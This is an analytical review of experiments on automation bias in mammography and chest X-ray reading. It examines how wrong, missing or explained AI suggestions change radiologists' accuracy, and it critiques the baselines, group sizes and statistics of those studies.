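The lack of a difference is weak evidence about explanations. Participants looked at the case attributes for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they were available, so most readings with the full explanation effectively used only the heatmap. The groups were also small. An even split of the 92 radiologists across the seven groups would put about 13 in each, giving only about 105 ratings with wrong advice per group.

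The error measure may be a bigger problem. The researchers defined error as the distance between the radiologist's category and the true one, and when they grouped radiologists by previous experience with AI, the average errors were 0.05 and 0.06 categories. Since 36% of all ratings were off by at least one category, averages that small are possible only if ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. The comparison of explanation groups seems to use the same kind of average. If so, a heatmap that halved the errors in both directions could have left the average almost unchanged, because the deliberately wrong suggestions were evenly split between too high and too low.

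The other four groups had all the explanations. Beforehand, one watched a video about the potential of medical AI, one a video about its pitfalls, one a video covering both, and one no video. Errors did not differ significantly among these groups either, but the same doubts about group size and measurement apply. Neither explanations nor warnings seem to have removed the effect of wrong suggestions, though either might have reduced it.

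### Readers who left the suggestion closed

The suggestion stayed hidden until the radiologist clicked a button, which radiologists did on 84% of the mammograms. They rated 65% of breasts correctly after opening the suggestion and 61% without opening it. The 61% looks like the unaided baseline that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Measured against it, correct suggestions would have raised accuracy by 17 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 33.

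Accuracy on the mammograms rated without the suggestion is not a usable baseline, because the radiologists chose when to skip it. They might have skipped it on mammograms they found easy. Their unaided accuracy on the rest would then have been lower, and the true fall smaller. Radiologists who often skipped the suggestion may also have been better or more careless than the others. Many of these readings were also made with the heatmap. Radiologists opened the heatmap alone on 8% of mammograms, and looked at neither the heatmap nor the suggestion on another 8%.

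Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues observe that correct ratings made without the suggestion came mainly from clearly normal or clearly abnormal breasts. Their figures don't show that these cases were easier than the others, though, because categories 2 and 5 made up 71% of correct ratings both without the suggestion and after radiologists had opened a correct one. Rating times are a better hint that radiologists tended to leave the suggestion closed on easier cases. Ratings made without it took about 60 to 70 seconds on average, whether they were right or wrong, against 79 seconds overall, either because the cases seemed easy or because radiologists were taking less care.

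A 2026 eye-tracking study of cancers missed by an AI avoided this problem by having everyone read the full set both ways.

### The Milan study

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) did include unaided reading. Between March and June 2024, six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times: alone, then with an AI's suggested category, then with the category and a heatmap. The experiment took place at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, with at least a month between sessions, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Unlike the 2023 experiments, it used a real model. The researchers moved the model's suggestion up or down by one category on 30% of the mammograms without telling the radiologists.

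For half of the altered cases, readers saw the wrong suggestion before giving a rating, and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). For the other half, they gave a rating first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. They changed a correct rating towards the wrong suggestion in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%).

The 33.9% rate is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring a fall in accuracy. Each of the 61 readings was correct before the reader saw the advice and wrong afterwards. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy on those cases by about 34 percentage points, minus any ratings that changed from wrong to right. The 36.1% rate is harder to interpret because it can include readers who would have chosen the same wrong category without the advice.

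When readers gave a rating first, they followed wrong advice at a rate only two points lower, although the drop should have been much larger. That rate was also well above the roughly 20% in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled. The two Milan rates give little reason to expect that many errors would be prevented if hospitals required an unaided reading before showing the AI's result, an option suggested by the account in AuntMinnieEurope.

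*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, published in June 2026, reports an experiment in which ten trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone and then again with an AI's output. They changed the category in only 9.7% of readings. This is not clear evidence of firmer resistance than in Milan, because the figure includes readings where the AI gave no reason to change anything, whereas the Milan rate covers only cases with altered advice. The trainees' reasons for changing a category were fairly evenly divided between noticing something they had overlooked, after the AI drew attention to it, and trusting the AI more than themselves. A count of revisions therefore does not distinguish a second look at the image from deference.

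### Why the Milan rate is lower

In the Cologne-led experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers were wrong on about 80% of the cases with wrong advice, while the Milan readers followed such advice in about a third. Part of this gap arises because the 80% includes every wrong rating, while the Milan rates include only ratings that followed the advice.

Different counting methods do not explain the whole gap. When the advice was wrong, about two-thirds of the ratings that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected erred in the same direction as the suggestion, still nearly twice the Milan rate. The frequency of wrong advice doesn't explain the gap either, since suggestions were wrong on 27% of breasts in their experiment and 30% of mammograms in Milan.

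The readers are a more likely explanation. Those in Milan were breast radiologists, whereas more than half of the 92 in the online experiment read fewer than ten mammograms a week. The Milan readers had also seen every mammogram a month earlier, without advice, and may have remembered some. They had no warm-up in which the AI was always right. None of the experiments varied these conditions separately, so the lower rate can't be attributed to any one of them.

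Heatmaps may also have helped. In the third Milan session, readers followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second, about half the earlier rates. This seems to contradict the finding that explanations made no difference. The effect is smaller in the study's adjusted statistical model. When the advice came first, the odds of following wrong advice were 44% lower, which would reduce a rate of 36% to about 24%.

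Even the smaller effect may not be due to the heatmaps. The session with heatmaps came last, when the readers were seeing the mammograms for the third time and had already spent a session with an AI that was often wrong. Some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the mammograms or growing distrust of the AI. To separate these from the effect of the heatmaps, the study would have needed half of the readers to use heatmaps in the second session.

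Planting errors in this way may also have made the heatmaps more useful than they would be with a model's natural errors. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. The researchers changed the suggested category, but the heatmap presumably still reflected the model's original analysis, so a careful reader could notice that the two did not fit. When a real model misjudges a mammogram, the same faulty analysis produces both the category and the heatmap, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

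Advice that the researchers left unaltered helped modestly. On those mammograms, diagnostic accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with the AI and heatmap, though familiarity could account for some of that increase too. Half of the women in the sample had cancer, far more than in screening, so neither the benefit nor the rate of misplaced trust would apply directly to a screening clinic.

### Does experience protect readers?

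In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly despite a wrong suggestion, more than twice the figure for inexperienced readers. Experienced readers may be better at resisting bad advice, or they may be better at reading mammograms with or without advice.

If, to use invented baselines, the inexperienced readers would have scored 55% on both sets of mammograms when working alone and the very experienced ones 75%, then wrong advice lowered their scores by about 35 and 30 points respectively. Right advice would have raised the inexperienced readers' scores by 25 points and the very experienced readers' by only seven. That would explain why all three groups scored about 80% when the suggestion was right, and it would mean that experience affected the gain from right advice more than the loss from wrong advice.

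The direction of the errors is some evidence that experienced readers really did resist wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was too high, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias towards it, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. But the moderately experienced group had spent an average of only 13 months on mammography, despite having 5.4 years of experience overall, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), so it is not surprising that their accuracy with wrong advice was close to that of the beginners. The evidence that long experience helps therefore comes from only the five very experienced readers.

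Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had many more participants and found no significant effect of experience with mammography or with AI tools. Their comparison used the average in which high and low ratings cancel out, so it would probably have missed a difference in how often people followed wrong advice.

In Milan, the least experienced readers followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases when it came first, and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had only two readers and 60 such cases, so the difference amounts to seven readings, and one unusually trusting reader could have produced it. Dratsch and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, so experience probably helps somewhat. But neither experiment justifies assuming that a hospital's senior radiologists will catch an AI's mistakes.

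### The category and the next step

A BI-RADS category combines a reading of the image with the next step in care. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) scored the two separately in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports on 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either matched the report or conflicted with it. When the estimate conflicted, the trainees chose the right category less often, but the drop was not statistically significant. Their accuracy in choosing the next step fell significantly.

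The AI in this experiment gave only a risk estimate, which is analysis, but wrong estimates more clearly harmed the choice of action than the diagnosis. This may be because a written report already describes the finding in terms that largely determine its category, which leaves the next step more open to influence. If an estimate can distort the choice of treatment without changing the diagnosis, then scoring only the diagnosis will understate the harm from wrong analysis and make an aid that gives no recommendation look safer than it is.

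## Screening mammograms in which the AI misses the cancer

In the BI-RADS experiments, the AI suggested a category for every mammogram. Marking software only points to suspicious places, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. When the software misses a cancer, it shows nothing false, but the reader knows it has checked the whole image, so the missing mark amounts to wrong advice that the place is not suspicious.

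Screening studies usually report sensitivity (the share of women with cancer whom readers recall) and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom readers don't recall).

### How much a missing mark tells the reader

An English trial of computer-aided detection (CAD), an older generation of marking software, suggests how reassuring the absence of marks can be. A third of the 180 cases had cancer. Most of the healthy cases also had at least one mark, so a mark raised the chance of cancer only modestly. When the software marked nothing, at most about one case in four had cancer. The absence of marks was more informative than their presence, although the software's makers had intended people to use only the marks.

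Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested how readers perform when the software fails to mark a cancer. They gave 20 readers from the trial 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. Of those 30, the software had marked the right place in 10, only wrong places in 11, and nothing in 9. The readers did so badly that the researchers ran a second study, in which 19 other readers saw the same cases without the software.

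| Case | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, right place marked | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Cancer, only wrong places marked | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Cancer, nothing marked | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| Healthy, something marked | 92% | 87% | +5 points |
| Healthy, nothing marked | 94% | 88% | +6 points |

The most striking result, 21% of cancers found with the software and 46% without it, covers only the nine cancers for which the software made no marks at all. Across all 20 cancers that the software missed, readers found about 39% with it and 57% without it.

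Six experienced readers re-examined these cancers, knowing where each one was, and their comments led the researchers to conclude that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Leaving those out raises both figures for the unmarked cancers, to 33% with the software and 54% without it, but barely changes the gap between them.

A more serious problem is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with the software had more radiologists (12 of 20, against six of 19), so weaker qualifications probably do not explain its results. But this group also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, even when the software had marked the cancer correctly. Perhaps its members were less inclined to recall anyone. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers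 reflects that, missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points, and misplaced marks for only about four of the 13.

The readers were told to study the films before looking at the marks, but this evidently did not protect them. Not all of them noticed that the software had become much less reliable. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

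### The same readers with and without a commercial AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) has a better baseline, because the same people read every case with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI made by Lunit, which marked any region it gave a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. The researchers used the AI's own errors rather than planting any. It had missed the cancer in 14 of the 40 women who had one, and had marked healthy tissue in 14 of the 20 who did not.

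On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found about ten of the cancers alone and five or six with the AI. The AI also wrongly marked 14 healthy women, but the readers' median specificity on these women rose from 21% to 39% with the AI. A typical reader correctly cleared about three of them alone and five or six with the AI. Both changes were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004), according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

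The 32-point fall on missed cancers is close to the fall of about 34 points in the Milan experiment, where the AI suggested a complete BI-RADS category. This gives no sign that readers are safer when the software supplies less of the answer. However, the two results don't properly compare degrees of automation, because the Milan experiment counted exact categories while this one counted decisions to recall. Lunit's marks also came with scores, so they already contained some analysis.

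The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, 28 of 60, so the set can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. As in the BI-RADS experiments, so many errors may have made the readers warier than they would be at work. On the other hand, Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little previous experience with such software. They had therefore had little chance to learn where it fails.

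Two-thirds of the women in the British experiment had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in real screening, and this probably inflated the share of cancers that readers found without AI. Readers recall far more women when cancer is common. Without AI, these readers recalled 79% of the healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, a rate no screening programme could tolerate. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists reread 758 old screening examinations, half of them from women with cancer. Without AI, they reached a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%, compared with 61% and 98% for the radiologists who had originally read the same images in routine screening. In a clinic, where the rarity of cancer itself causes misses, the readers in the British experiment would probably find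 fewer than 71% of the 14 cancers on their own, so there would be fewer detections for the AI to prevent.

All the readers also read the mammograms alone first and with the AI second. Remembering the cases should, if anything, have helped them find the cancers, so it is unlikely to explain the lower sensitivity. But readers might have become less willing to call patients back for further tests on the second reading, with or without AI. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have separated its effect from that of reading order.

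### Why false marks did not do the same harm

If readers recalled fewer women overall, that would explain both of the British results, because they would miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found this pattern in the second half of their experiment, when three radiologists reread the examinations six weeks later with AI from the same company. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists had moved towards it on both measures. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had previously missed.

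After seeing the AI's output, the radiologists dropped a suspicion 168 times and raised a new one six times. In 161 of the 168 cases, they had first rated the finding 3 on a five-point scale, which indicates doubt. They rarely changed their minds about findings they had rated 4 or 5. The AI's output seems to have settled their doubts about findings they had already noticed. They were right to drop about two-thirds of these suspicions, but the other third were cancers.

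Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this drift towards the AI's threshold from over-reliance that increases mistakes of every kind. They think the drift could be useful, because it would make readers more consistent and could reduce unnecessary recalls. Whether it is useful depends on how many more cancers readers would miss, which their experiment exaggerates by including so many women with the disease. In ordinary screening, a much larger share of the suspicions that readers dropped would be false alarms.

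The scores on the marks may also have made a difference. AuntMinnie shows one of the healthy women from the British experiment, whose images had three marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers recalled her without the AI, but only two did with it. In their own experiment, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a score of 40 as the threshold for a recall by the company's AI, and this woman's highest scores were just below that. The researchers classed the marks as false positives, but a reader could sensibly have taken the low scores as reassurance. One example can't establish how many of the 14 cases were like this.

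The rise in specificity is therefore weak evidence that readers are good at resisting false alarms. Hall concludes from it that readers' scepticism towards the AI's marks is reasonably well calibrated, which is too generous, because a typical reader using the AI still recalled about 61% of the healthy women it had wrongly marked. The result does show that, on balance, these wrong marks did not lead readers to make more false recalls than they made without the AI.

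The fixed order is a weakness of both experiments, but it probably doesn't explain the whole shift. In the 2004 studies, each group read the cases only once, and the readers with the software still recalled fewer women. In the earlier English trial, the researchers randomised the order of aided and unaided reading, and the software had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity. But when readers were unsure about a healthy woman without the software, their decisions with it tended to be closer to "no recall". Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers were treating the absence of marks as reassurance. They found no such systematic change for women with cancer.

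According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues advise makers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding more marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. These two aims conflict if a maker reduces misses by lowering the threshold for a mark. If the software marks almost everything, as the old CAD system did, an image without marks is rarer and may reassure readers more. A lower threshold could then leave fewer cancers unmarked but make readers more likely to miss each of them. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied the threshold.

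### Where readers look

Readers might miss an unmarked cancer because they search less, or because they see it and decide it doesn't matter. Alberdi and colleagues raised both possibilities but could not tell them apart. Taib and colleagues recorded eye movements and found that readers made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) on the cases where the AI missed the cancer. The rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, or about one fewer fixation in a half-minute reading.

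When the AI falsely marked mammograms of healthy women, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie attributes this change to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract attributes it to the false marks. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that correct AI output did not alter fixations and that the missed cancers reflect "reduced search effort". The direction of the changes fits that explanation.

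But these changes are much smaller than the drop in sensitivity. A 6% fall in the rate of fixations is unlikely to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found alone, unless the missing fixations were concentrated where the cancers were. An average over the whole image can't rule that out. Readers may instead have looked at the cancers and dismissed them, which would be consistent with the Swedish radiologists dropping doubtful findings. Both probably happened, and the eye-tracking results don't show which was more common.

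In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Jessie Gommers and her colleagues measured where radiologists looked as well as how often their gaze stopped. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without a different commercial AI. With the AI, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the lesions instead of 4.4, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. They were also better overall at telling cancer from healthy tissue, though neither sensitivity nor specificity clearly changed on its own.

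When the marks are in the right place, this is a more efficient way to search. The risk is that a cancer is in the part of the breast the reader no longer looks at. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers said that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases. If a cancer gets a low score and no mark, the radiologist spends less time on it for the same reason. Gommers thought the danger of wrong advice was relatively low, because several studies have found AI to be as good as radiologists. That is a good argument that wrong advice is uncommon, but the AI's accuracy doesn't make a reader any more likely to catch an error when one occurs.

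### A better total in the Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) is the final report on the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious places and scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the rest, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI therefore determined how many radiologists read each examination, which is more automation than a marking tool provides.

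Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% with ordinary screening, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers. The upper end of that range is just within the limit of 20% more that the researchers had set in advance for calling the AI no worse.

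The rise in sensitivity comes more from extra cancers found at screening than from fewer cancers missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, 76 more than the 262 in the other group, while the AI group had 82 interval cancers, 11 fewer than the other group's 93. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have surfaced years later or never. Springer Medicine reports that two commentators on the trial's interim results raised a similar question about the higher number of early, non-invasive cancers in the AI group.

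None of this shows how radiologists did on the cancers that the AI missed. Suppose there are 1,000 cancers, and the AI marks 900 and misses 100. The 900/100 split is invented, but the totals in the table match the trial's sensitivities.

| | Found among the 900 the AI marks | Found among the 100 it misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening without AI | 678 | 60 | 738 |
| Screening with AI, no harm on the misses | 745 | 60 | 805 |
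| Screening with AI, severe harm on the misses | 785 | 20 | 805 |

In the last row, radiologists find only a third as many of the cancers the AI misses as they would without AI, a fall of 40 percentage points. The total is the same as in the row above because the AI helps them find enough of the other 900 to make up the difference. The total matters most to a hospital deciding whether to install the software, but the middle column shows whether wrong advice misleads radiologists.

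That column requires comparing cancers with low AI scores in the two groups. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, said in a January 2026 interview with Allegretto that this work was under way (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). Her team was running the same AI on the control group's examinations to compare radiologists' performance on examinations with similar scores. The team was also reviewing the interval cancers to see which had been visible at screening.

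Even that comparison won't isolate the effect of advice. Low-scored examinations in the AI group were read by one radiologist who knew the AI's assessment, while similar examinations in the control group were read by two who didn't. If radiologists find fewer of the low-scored cancers with AI, the cause could be misplaced reassurance or the lack of a second reader. The trial had no group in which the AI marked images but two radiologists still read every examination, so it can't show whether the AI's misses did more harm when the AI also decided how many radiologists read each one.

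### Cancers in examinations that the AI called normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) does have counts for examinations that the AI rated unsuspicious. The study followed about 462,000 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI. This software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net", which raised an alert if a radiologist was about to pass an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious. The AI assessed everyone's images, but radiologists who used their ordinary software never saw the result.

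When at least one of the two radiologists used the AI, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or about 13 per 100,000. When neither used it, so the tag was hidden, they found 25 among 107,164, or about 23 per 100,000. At that rate, they would have found 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20. The relative drop of about 45% happens to match the one in the British experiment. It may underestimate the tag's effect, because in more than half of the AI group the second radiologist read without the tag.

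This is not a reliable measurement of the same effect. The counts are small enough for chance to matter. Radiologists also decided examination by examination whether to use the AI, and their choices were related to the tag, since normal tags made up 59% of the AI group and 53% of the other. They may have used their ordinary software for the images that looked harder. If the normal tag had made radiologists careless, they should have recalled fewer of the women who had one, but they recalled slightly more in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000) than in the other (10.8). The AI group may have had fewer cancers to find among these women.

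Readers spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one that the AI left unclassified. Many of the tagged examinations would have been easy anyway, and the study could not measure reading times without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the tag's reassurance.

Whatever happened on those examinations had little effect on the cancer detection rate, the result that matters most to a screening programme. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the rate was 17.6% higher with AI, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.7. Radiologists accepted a safety-net alert for 204 women who turned out to have cancer, though the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without it. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody had read the examinations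 the AI tagged as normal and screening had missed every cancer among them.

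## Chest radiographs read with and without the AI's location mark

Software that checks chest X-rays for lung cancer can give a verdict on the whole image, mark a suspicious place, or do both. Commercial tools typically show a mark with a confidence score, according to *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (2023). In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) compared an aid that gave only a verdict with a version that also marked the place. They planted errors in the aid's results and had every image read unaided as well, so their experiment can measure how much each version improved or worsened the readings.

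### Four readings of the same 90 X-rays

Between September 2020 and January 2022, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each image, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

They first read the images alone. In the other three sessions, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and the experimenter read it aloud. One of the researchers, not a real AI, had chosen all the labels, making 78 right and 12 wrong. The wrong ones were four cancers labelled "Normal" and eight healthy patients labelled "Abnormal".

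In one of the two label-only sessions, the experimenter said that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in the other he or she said that the company would delete it. The order of these two sessions varied between radiologists. In the final session the result again stayed in the file, and a box outlined the suspicious region whenever the label was "Abnormal". The researchers analysed five of the six radiologists, leaving out one who had guessed that they might be studying his or her behaviour.

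The table gives the error rates on the 12 wrong-advice cases. The fall is the rise in errors compared with reading alone.

| What readers saw | Cancers missed when labelled "Normal" | Fall | Healthy patients sent for CT when labelled "Abnormal" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | | 51.4% | |
| Label, kept on file | 33.0% | 30.3 points | 86.0% | 34.6 points |
| Label, deleted | 26.7% | 24.0 points | 80.5% | 29.1 points |
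| Label and box, kept on file | 20.7% | 18.0 points | 80.5% | 29.1 points |

The radiologists ordered fewer CT scans for the mislabelled cancers and more for the mislabelled healthy patients. A general reluctance to recall patients, like the one in the mammography experiments with marking software, can't explain both effects. The word "Abnormal" is also harder to take as reassurance than a mark with a low score. The eight mislabelled healthy X-rays were unusually hard to read. Readers working alone sent about half of these patients for CT, compared with 23% of the other healthy patients.

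The aid helped when its label was right. According to the supplement by Bernstein and colleagues, readers found 88.3% of the correctly labelled cancers without the aid, 95.1% with the label and 97.8% with the label and box. They cleared 77.3% of the correctly labelled healthy patients without the aid, 89.7% with the label and 90.7% with both. Across all 45 cancers, including the four mislabelled ones, readers found about 89% without the aid, 93% with the label and 96% with both. The aid was therefore worth having at this error rate, despite the harm it did when the label was wrong.

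For cancers, adding the box raised the gain from correct advice from 6.8 to 9.5 points and cut the fall from wrong advice from 30.3 to 18.0 points. If the box counts as more automation, wrong advice did less harm with more automation, which is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

### Why the box may not have reduced the misses

The box appeared only with an "Abnormal" label, so for the four mislabelled cancers, radiologists saw the word "Normal" and no box in both sessions. If the boxes reduced the misses, they did so indirectly, by changing how people read the other images.

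Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on the images that had them, leaving radiologists with more energy to search the rest. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes and again without them. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the readers' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and their gaze covered more of the lungs. This evidence is indirect because the radiologists always read the images with boxes first, when the images were new to them, and the comparison was with no AI at all rather than with a label alone.

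The order of the sessions is another possible explanation. By the time the boxes appeared, Bernstein's radiologists were reading the images for the fourth time. They might have remembered a subtle nodule, or grown more sceptical of AI labels after two sessions with them. The sessions were on average almost four months apart, so memory was probably weak. The readers also didn't improve in general, since they cleared about the same share of correctly labelled healthy patients in all three AI sessions. Neither point rules out growing scepticism, which would matter most on cases where the label was wrong.

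The difference may also be due to chance. Five readers each read four cancers per session, for a total of 20 readings, so the gap between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The published percentages come from a statistical model, so they don't correspond to whole readings. Bernstein and colleagues report p = .04 for this gap. A simple paired test on three readings that all changed in the same direction gives p = .25, so the statistical significance depends heavily on the model.

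The size of the fall is also uncertain because the researchers chose the wrong-advice cases from images that the group had read well in the first session, then used that session as the unaided baseline. They chose these images to show that AI could mislead radiologists who would otherwise have been right. Some of those good readings were probably luck, and a second unaided reading would have gone worse. Readers missed 11.7% of the other cancers when working alone. If that were also the true rate for these four, which had small or subtle nodules, the fall would be about 21 points with the label and 9 with the box. Bernstein and colleagues argue instead that choosing easy cases made readers harder to mislead and so understated the effect. Both could be true, but only the overstatement from lucky readings follows from how the fall was calculated. It doesn't affect the gap between the label and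 the box, because both falls use the same baseline.

The false-positive cases are a fairer comparison of the two aids because the box was on the screen. In those cases, the fall was 34.6 points with the label and 29.1 with the box. The difference is about two readings out of 40 and was not significant even in the researchers' own test (p = .19).

### More automation, or easier checking?

A label that says "Abnormal" leaves the radiologist to find the abnormality. In a reader study of a newer AI system, reported in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists noted that with only a label, such as "pneumothorax", they still had to go back over the image to locate and describe the finding. A box shows them where the AI located it. On the scale of stages and levels, a label with a box is therefore more automated than the label alone, though both automate only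 the gathering and analysis of information.

The argument against counting the box as more automation is that Bernstein's radiologists didn't have to report a location. They answered yes or no to a CT scan, and the AI's label had already nearly given them the answer. The box gave them a way to check the label. To reject "Abnormal" without a box, a radiologist has to search both lungs and be satisfied that nothing is there. With a box covering between a sixth and a quarter of one lung, looking inside it and recognising a normal shadow may be enough.

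Both accounts could be true, but they predict different results when the advice is wrong. A false box should do more harm than a false label if the box matters mainly because it replaces the reader's own search, and less harm if it matters mainly because it makes the claim easier to check. Bernstein's false positives slightly favor the easier-checking account, but two readings can't settle the question. The comparison doesn't apply to the missed cancers, because a "Normal" label has no location to show, so both aids supplied the same amount of automation.

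A much larger experiment, run in 2022 and 2023, randomly assigned 457 American hospital clinicians to see an AI's diagnosis with or without a heatmap of the X-ray. The patients had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Their unaided accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and 4.4 with it. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without the heatmap and 9.1 with it. The gain was slightly larger and the fall slightly smaller with the heatmap, the same direction as in Bernstein's experiment. But the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 7-point benefit to a 3-point harm from the heatmap.

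The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians who saw these heatmaps still did much worse than they had without AI, although the heatmaps should have made the bias easy to catch. A mark that exposes an error doesn't help much if people fail to recognise what it shows. A real model's marks will often be more plausible than these. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that when an AI is wrong, a correct explanation misleads users into agreeing with it. Bernstein's team placed the false boxes where crowded vessels or overlapping shadows could pass for a tumour, so checking the box might have given a radiologist a reason to believe it.

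### Boxes compared with example images

Another American experiment, run in 2022 and published in 2024, compared two ways of explaining the same diagnosis. Its 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays, looking at each image before seeing advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two, and the experimenters randomly varied which two.

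Each participant received only one of two kinds of explanation. A "local" explanation put labelled boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. A "global" explanation showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own.

| Diagnostic accuracy | With boxes (local) | With an example image (global) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% | +7.5 points |
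| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 points |

Physicians did clearly better with boxes when the advice was correct, but the two explanations did not differ significantly when it was wrong (p = .39). Nobody gave an unaided diagnosis, so it is unknown how much correct advice helped or wrong advice hurt with each explanation. The table still shows how the explanations differed, because both groups saw the same X-rays and the unknown baseline cancels out. With boxes, the gain from correct advice was 7.5 points larger and the fall from wrong advice was 2.5 points larger.

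The second figure is very uncertain. It comes from 191 readings with boxes and 238 with example images, and a rough calculation that treats the readings as independent gives a range from a fall 6 points smaller to one 11 points larger. There could easily be a real trade-off within that range. The experiment shows a larger benefit from correct advice, but no clear change in the harm from wrong advice.

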